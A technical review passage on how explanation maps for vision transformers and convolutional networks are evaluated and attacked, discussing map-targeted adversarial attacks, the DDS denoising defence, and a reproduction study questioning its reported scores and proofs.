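The choice of $k$ also sets the score an unrelated map would get. Two random maps have an expected overlap of $k/n$, which is 50% for three patches out of six but only about 10% for 20 out of 196. Their expected rank correlation is zero. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), which tests text models, takes the top 50% of words and replaces negative correlations with zero. Both choices make unrelated maps appear partly similar. For example, correlations of −0.4 and 0.4 would average 0.2 with negatives replaced, instead of zero.

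Rank correlation gives the same weight to reordering unimportant background patches as to reordering the most important ones, while top-k overlap ignores patches outside the top k. Neither measure reflects the sizes of the scores. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2). The order is the same, so both measures equal 1, although the scores are quite different and could lead to different predictions.

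Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used both measures in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, computing the overlap over the top 1,000 pixels. They call an interpretation fragile if a second image that looks the same and gets the same label can have a substantially different map. The label must stay the same because a map that changes along with the label may be correct both times.

### From a matching mask to a faithful explanation

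A map is faithful if it shows what the model actually relied on. Hu and colleagues treat the object masks as ground truth for explanation maps, following Chefer and colleagues. This use of the masks depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The classifier chose its label because of the pixels that show the object.
2. A faithful map gives its highest scores to the pixels that led to the label.
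3. The mask contains exactly the pixels that show the object.
4. An unfaithful map would be unlikely to match the mask.

The first three premises imply that a faithful map will match the mask. Concluding that a matching map is faithful also requires the fourth.

The first premise fails if the classifier uses the background. Water is good evidence for a boat, so a classifier that relies on it may still be accurate. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the water and score lower for it. Selvaraju and colleagues list finding dataset biases as one use of GradCAM, and a map can reveal a bias like this only if it is allowed to highlight regions outside the object.

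The masks can mislead even when researchers use them to compare several maps of one model, which is mostly how they are used. If the model relies on the background, every map scores lower, but the map that shows this reliance most accurately loses the most. The masks are even less suitable for attacked images. If PGD makes a classifier label a picture of a cat as "dog", the cat's outline is a poor guide to where the evidence for "dog" lies.

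The classifier may also need only part of the object. If it recognises a bird by its head, a map that highlights only the head is faithful but has a low mIoU. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. They left the question open and chose to improve results on the field's accepted benchmarks, including masks and pixel removal.

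The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because a separate segmentation model could outline the object almost perfectly without any information about the classifier. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Back to the Baseline* that a map people can understand may still misrepresent the model's internal processes. They cite earlier tests that replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that some methods' maps depended only on the image.

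All five maps use the classifier's own attention weights or gradients, so they are tied more closely to the classifier than a separate segmentation model would be. But scoring them against human annotations can still reward the wrong property. In a text experiment, Chefer and colleagues compared maps with the passages people had marked as reasons for a film review's verdict. Partial LRP highlighted both positive and negative words, whichever verdict it was supposed to explain. Chefer and colleagues note that this gave it an advantage, because the annotators had marked whole sentences containing both.

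Pixel-removal tests avoid these problems by using the classifier's output instead of an annotator's judgment. But an image with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in accuracy may come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the image. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 kinds of map on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 images, and filled the removed pixels with zeros, averages, noise or other values. They found that the ranking of the maps changed substantially with the fill values, and saw the same instability in a ViT.

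The choice of filling matters even for a linear model. Setting input $x_i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, while adding random noise changes it by an amount proportional to $w_i$. With weights of 3 and 1 and inputs of 0.1 and 0.9, the second input matters more under zeroing (0.9 against 0.3), but the first matters three times as much under noise. Both results are valid, because zeroing measures an input's contribution to the output and noise measures the output's sensitivity to that input.

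Insertion tests gave more consistent rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. No filling they tested removed information well while keeping the images close to the training data. They propose generating a filling for each model that produces no activity in the model's second-to-last layer.

ViTs may suffer less from this problem because they already work on patches, which makes removing a whole patch more natural. Comparing the two removal orders also helps, because if masking harmed the classifier only by making images look strange, accuracy would probably fall at a similar rate in both, as it did for LRP. The comparison isn't perfect, since one order may cut a compact hole in the object while the other removes scattered bits of background. Picard and colleagues also tried SRG, a measure designed to reduce the effect of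 the filling, but found that some of the effect remained.

Two tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results even when both rely on the model. You et al. compared two versions of LRP on BERT, a text transformer. The version that passes relevance only through the value vectors matched the effect of removing single words more closely, but the version that also passes it through the attention weights had done better in deletion and insertion tests.

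### Stable maps and faithful maps

A map is stable if it changes little when the image changes little, but a stable map doesn't necessarily show what the model relies on, so it may not be faithful. A map that always highlights the centre of the image has a top-k overlap of 100% under any attack, yet contains no information about the model. It might also match many object masks, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Conversely, if a small change to the image makes the model rely on something else, a faithful map has to change too.

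Hu and colleagues nevertheless count stability as part of faithfulness. They call a ViT faithful if, for every change to the image up to a given size, the top-k overlap stays above one threshold and the difference between the prediction distributions stays below another. Neither condition compares the map with what the model computes. A model that gave every image the same label and the same map would satisfy both. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), who repeated the work in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, object that the definition describes robustness and that "robust ViT" would be a better name.

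Other work keeps the properties separate. *DAVE* (2026) uses bounding boxes to score how well a map locates the object and pixel deletion to score how faithful it is. *There is More to Attention* (2025) lists deletion tests under correctness and defines stability as how similar maps are for similar inputs.

Hu and colleagues reasonably want maps to be stable, because noise can easily distort an unstable map and make it unreliable for diagnosing a model. If two images look identical and the model gives them the same label with the same confidence, it probably used similar evidence for both, so very different maps are a reason to doubt at least one of them, though not proof that either is wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that where a network's decision boundary bends sharply, a tiny step can change the gradient's direction without changing the label. A gradient-based map would then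 change because the model's sensitivity to its inputs had changed.

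## What the attack does to explanation maps

Ordinary PGD raises the loss for the true class, and the explanation map changes as a side effect. Other attacks are designed to change the map while holding the prediction fixed. The label and confidence look normal, so the user has no warning that the map has changed.

### Attacks aimed at the map

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the second aim as a constrained problem. If $m(x)$ is the map of image $x$ and $D$ measures how far apart two maps are, the attacker solves

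$$\max_\delta D\big(m(x),\, m(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

Their method is PGD with $D$ in place of the class loss. The label condition doesn't affect the direction of the steps. At the end, the attack returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept their label along the way. They tried three choices of $D$:

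- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker chooses.

The attacks ran for 300 steps on each of 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. The top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the maps far more than random noise did, while every predicted label stayed the same and the confidence barely changed. In one targeted example with ε = 8/255, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

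Random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by 8/255 kept, on average, less than 30% of a map's top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000, so a low overlap alone does not show that an attack was well designed. The noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps, which suggests that much of the lost overlap came from neighbouring pixels swapping ranks. A ViT's map has only 196 patches, so this should affect it less.

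Gradient-based maps change under attack because the class score is a curved function of the input. A change $\delta$ to the image alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer, $S = g(w^\top x)$, where the change $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ alters each pixel's importance score by a proportion that grows with the number of inputs. This proportion is the same for every pixel, so the pixels' ranking and their shares of the total stay the same. Only a deeper network can make some pixels' scores rise relative to others.

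They also used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to compare the direction that changes the map most with the direction that changes the class score most, and reported that the two tend to be orthogonal. This explains how an attack can change the map without changing the label. It also means that PGD on the class loss is a poor way to find the worst possible map, so a map that changes little under ordinary PGD may still change a lot under an attack aimed at it.

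Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the attacked map match one of their own choosing. With $m^*$ as the target map and $g$ as the network's output, they minimised

$$\|m(x') - m^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output from changing. They set no ε, but clipped the result to valid pixel values and checked afterwards how similar the original and altered images were. For each of six kinds of map, they attacked 100 ImageNet images on VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, using another image's map as each target. After a few thousand steps, the maps closely resembled their targets. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Three other convolutional networks gave similar results.

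Both groups had to work around ReLU. The gradient of a gradient-based map involves second derivatives, and those of ReLU are zero wherever they exist. They therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with a smooth substitute, softplus, and tested the finished image on the original:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the normalised gradient maps of two images with the same output differ by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between the images, measured along the surface of constant output, where $C$ depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore gives a more stable map, and they proposed computing the map with β near 1 while still using the original network for the prediction. This largely restored the original maps. The smoothed maps were also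 more resistant to direct attack than the unsmoothed ones. However, a smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

### Map attacks on transformers

Transformers remove one of these obstacles because GELU and softmax are smooth. Raw attention and rollout are even easier to attack because they contain only attention weights, which the attacker can change using first derivatives. GradCAM and transformer attribution contain gradients, so attacking them requires second derivatives.

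Recent work suggests that transformers are vulnerable. *eXIAA* (2025) builds each attack from photographs of the class the model ranks second, and reports that the method was more effective on transformer architectures. Confidence in the original label changed by less than 5% on average, except at the strongest settings, where the change could exceed 10%. The experiments covered three explanation methods that work on any network (saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of DeepLIFT), but not rollout or transformer attribution.

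*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An attacker with only partial knowledge of the system can steer the explanation map towards a chosen target while CLIP's prediction stays the same. The paper reports that this works across several architectures and kinds of map, and presents it as the first systematic demonstration for CLIP. It also cites a 2023 attack that moves the highlighted area to a region the attacker chooses.

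### Ordinary PGD and a denoising defence

An attack on the class loss can also change the explanation map, even though the attacker didn't target it. The change is a by-product of the new label. *What Helps---and What Hurts* uses the ratio of positive to negative contributions in a ViT's map to detect adversarial examples.

Hu and colleagues measured this kind of by-product and proposed a defence against it. They attacked ViTs with the common PGD setting of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps. (An appendix gives α as ε/5, or 1.6/255, but 10 steps of that size still let a pixel cross its whole permitted range.) They computed five kinds of map for the attacked images: raw attention, rollout, GradCAM, LRP and transformer attribution. They scored the maps mainly by how well they agreed with the object masks in ImageNet-segmentation.

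Their defence, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), cleans the image before an ordinary ViT sees it:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the image.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones in small steps. At this noise level it takes 45 steps.
3. Give the cleaned image to the ViT and compute the label and the map.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and combine the maps.

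DDS adds noise meant to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model to restore a natural-looking picture. The ViT does not need retraining. With transformer attribution on an attacked ViT, DDS raised pixel accuracy from 73% to 76%, mIoU from 62% to 65% and mean average precision from 90% to 93%.

### The reproduction

Kurek and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiments in 2025 with the same attack settings and two noisy samples per image for DDS. The table gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU for ViT-B. The first column of scores is for clean images, produced with the same code as Kurek and colleagues' attacked results.

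| Map | No attack, Kurek and colleagues | PGD, Hu and colleagues | PGD, Kurek and colleagues | PGD and DDS, Kurek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.9% / 46.4% | 65% / 54% | 64% / 43% | 67% / 46% |
| Rollout | 77.6% / 59.9% | 67% / 56% | 72% / 52% | 76% / 58% |
| GradCAM | 65.9% / 41.3% | 69% / 58% | 67% / 42% | 69% / 47% |
| LRP | 66.5% / 40.7% | 71% / 60% | 66% / 40% | 66% / 41% |
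| Transformer attribution | 79.7% / 62.0% | 73% / 62% | 73% / 52% | 77% / 58% |

In the reproduction, the attack lowered transformer attribution by about 7 points of pixel accuracy and 10 points of mIoU, and DDS recovered more than half of each loss. GradCAM's scores rose slightly under attack, and LRP's hardly changed. The attack would appear to improve LRP by 15 points if its score under attack were compared with the clean score of 51.1% that Chefer and colleagues published. That difference comes from the code Kurek and colleagues used for rollout and LRP. They followed a demonstration notebook by one of the original team, and the notebook handles these two maps differently.

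GradCAM with DDS scored higher on attacked images than GradCAM without DDS on clean ones, so DDS must do more than undo the attack. Smoothing the image or combining several maps may improve agreement with the masks by itself. Separating the two effects would require the mask scores for clean images with DDS, which the reproduction's tables don't include.

Attribution rollout, a newer method that the original study had not tested, performed best, reaching 78% pixel accuracy and 60% mIoU with DDS. In the pixel-removal tests, run on 4,000 validation images, the maps ranked in the same order as in the original study, but the size of the attack mattered less.

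The DDS defence is slow. On half of an A100 graphics processor, scoring transformer attribution on all 4,276 images took 57 minutes without DDS and just over 10 hours with it. DDS therefore added nearly 8 seconds per image, using two samples for each. Hu and colleagues had reported 0.32 seconds per sample and called the method efficient and promising for large-scale use. Kurek and colleagues disagree, though part of the difference in timing may be due to their own code, which denoised one image at a time.

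Kurek and colleagues also report that the scores in Hu and colleagues' main results table, which covers three models, three datasets and six methods, follow a regular pattern in all but two of the 144 cells. Each DeiT score is 0.01 above the matching ViT score, and each score for Swin, another transformer, is 0.02 above the ViT score. Transformer attribution scores 0.03 below its version with DDS. Each of the other four methods scores 0.02 below the one before it, or 0.01 below for classification accuracy. Kurek and colleagues do not say how the pattern arose.

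Kurek and colleagues asked the original team for the code. The team replied that the public version was out of date and the version used for the paper would appear soon. Kurek and colleagues never received it, and a second request, sent in April, was still unanswered when they published. They suggest that the newer code may have improved all the methods, which would explain the higher scores in the original paper. Their scores support the claim that DDS helps transformer attribution under this attack, but not the original ranking of the other four maps.

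### Accuracy under the attack

In the same table by Hu and colleagues, the attacked ViT has a classification accuracy of 0.78 to 0.82 without DDS and 0.85 with it. Undefended transformers did far worse in the tests by Bai and colleagues, where DeiT-S had already fallen to zero accuracy at half this budget.

The figure also varies with the kind of map, from 0.78 for raw attention to 0.82 for transformer attribution. A map computed after the prediction can't change the label, so the accuracy of a single ViT under a single attack should be the same for every map. Kurek and colleagues note that the paper never defines this measure, and they left it out of the reproduction.

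Two other tables in the original give different values for a ViT without DDS. In an ablation, which removes parts of the defence one by one, robust accuracy was 92.1% with neither the noise nor the denoising. In a smaller test, accuracy was 95.7% on clean images, 2.1% at 2/255, and zero from 4/255 upwards. Only the smaller test agrees with other groups' results. With DDS, accuracy in that test was 83.0% at 8/255. All percentages in the smaller test are multiples of 1/47, so it may have used just 47 images.

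The map scores also change abruptly with the budget. For raw attention on ViT, Hu and colleagues report a pixel accuracy of 65% at 8/255, 50% at 9/255 and 38% at 10/255. The last value is below the 50% expected from marking half the pixels at random. Nothing in the attack settings explains such a steep drop.

### The stability guarantee

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that DDS makes a ViT faithful, which they define as having stable maps and predictions, when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is large enough. Below, $R$ is the largest image change the guarantee covers, and $\gamma$ is the limit on how much the prediction distributions can differ.

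Kurek and colleagues dispute two of the theorems. One states that the label can't change if $\gamma$ is less than or equal to a certain bound. They change "less than or equal to" to "less than" and present the case of equality as a counterexample. But the lemma they use proves only that if the label changes, the difference must be at least as large as the bound. It doesn't prove that the label changes whenever the two are equal, so their argument exposes a gap in the proof at that single value, not a counterexample to the theorem.

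The inequality in their corrected version of the other theorem is reversed. It requires $\sigma^2$ to be at most the larger of two quantities, but their proof requires it to exceed both. As printed, the condition would hold with no noise, and every ordinary ViT would count as faithful. The original theorem has the inequality in the right direction. Their objection to its proof is stronger. One lemma uses the smallest change that keeps the top-k overlap, which is no change, when the argument needs the smallest change that breaks it. But the proof's steps do deal with maps whose overlap has broken, so the error may be only in the lemma's wording.

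A larger limitation lies in the size of the guarantee. For the ℓ∞ norm, the theorem of Hu and colleagues requires at least

$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{d\,a\,R^2}{2\gamma}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $a > 1$ is a setting of the measure that compares the distributions. Take a 224 × 224 colour image, noise of 8/255, and a model that chooses one class for 99% of the noisy samples and a second class for the rest. Even with the best choice of $a$, the theorems then guarantee the label only for changes up to about 0.04/255, some 200 times smaller than the budget in the experiments.

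The experiments also combine the maps differently from the theory. The guarantee applies to an average over the noise, and Hu and colleagues mention 100,000 repetitions as an example, which would take almost nine hours per image at 0.32 seconds each. In the experiments, they instead drop the lowest 10% of each map and take the maximum across maps at each point. The evidence for DDS at 8/255 is therefore experimental.

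### What a small drop means

The reproduced drops are small for an attack that probably changed nearly every label, but we can't interpret them as a sign of stable maps without knowing which class the maps explain. Kurek and colleagues don't state whether they used the original label or the new one after the attack, and the original description doesn't specify this either. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) avoids the ambiguity by defining the change in a map for the same class before and after the attack.

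Rollout provides a partial check because its map does not depend on the class, as *Protego* (2025), a method for detecting attacks on ViTs, also notes. In the reproduction, rollout lost about 8 points of mIoU on ViT-B and transformer attribution lost 10. A change of class can't explain rollout's loss, so the attack must have altered the attention weights.

DeiT shows a different pattern. Under attack, DDS raised the mIoU of transformer attribution from 46% to 60%, of attribution rollout from 45% to 61%, and of GradCAM from 39% to 47%. It lowered raw attention from 44% to 38%, and rollout and LRP by one point each. Kurek and colleagues suggest that DDS helps the methods that use gradients, but these are also the methods whose maps depend strongly on the class. If the software computed each map for the class the model predicted, DDS may have improved the maps only by restoring the right label.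 Recomputing all the maps for the true class would distinguish between the two explanations.

How to interpret the result also depends on whether the attacker's gradient passed through DDS. Kurek and colleagues describe applying the attack first and DDS afterwards, which suggests that they computed the changes on the ViT alone. If so, the result shows that DDS removes changes designed for a ViT without DDS. An adaptive attack would average the gradient over the random noise and either differentiate through the denoiser or treat the denoiser as leaving the image unchanged, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend.

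Hu and colleagues ran PGD on the smoothed classifier in one test. They found adversarial examples for 23% of images at 1.5 times the estimated safe radius and for 64% at twice that radius. They also tried AutoAttack on DDS, but accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher than under PGD at all five budgets. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. The gap amounts to only one or two images if the sample was 47, but one would also expect such a gap if AutoAttack did not account for the random noise.

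Even when the class is fixed and the attack is adaptive, a mask score could stay the same while the map changes completely. Suppose the object covers 60 of the 196 patches. The clean map marks the 30 patches on the object's left half, and the attacked map marks the 30 on its right half. Both maps have a pixel accuracy of 85% and an mIoU of 66%, but they share no marked patches.

This is a realistic danger with PGD, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that its changes tend to be largest around the foreground object. If PGD turns "cat" into "dog" by altering pixels on the cat, a faithful map for "dog" may highlight the cat too. The mask score would then stay high even though the model used quite different evidence.

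Pixel-removal tests are hard to interpret under attack. If the experimenter masks the attacked image, accuracy may already be near zero before any pixels are removed. The area under the accuracy curve is then small whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first, and a small area counts as a good result when the most relevant go first. If the experimenter masks the clean image instead, the test measures how well a map computed from the attacked image ranks the evidence in the clean one.

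Hu and colleagues report one score based on the map's values, the reciprocal of its average difference from a "ground-truth heat map", so higher is better. For DDS under ℓ∞ attacks, the score was 3.27 at 2/255, 11.90 at 4/255 and 4.74 at 8/255. The maps were furthest from the reference under the weakest attack, which makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of stability.

Their definition suggests a more direct test, the top-k overlap between the clean and attacked maps, but neither they nor Kurek and colleagues report it in their tables. The test should compare maps for the same class and include random noise of the same size as a baseline. It should also include an attack on the map itself, because ordinary PGD only tries to raise the class loss and may not find the largest changes to the map.
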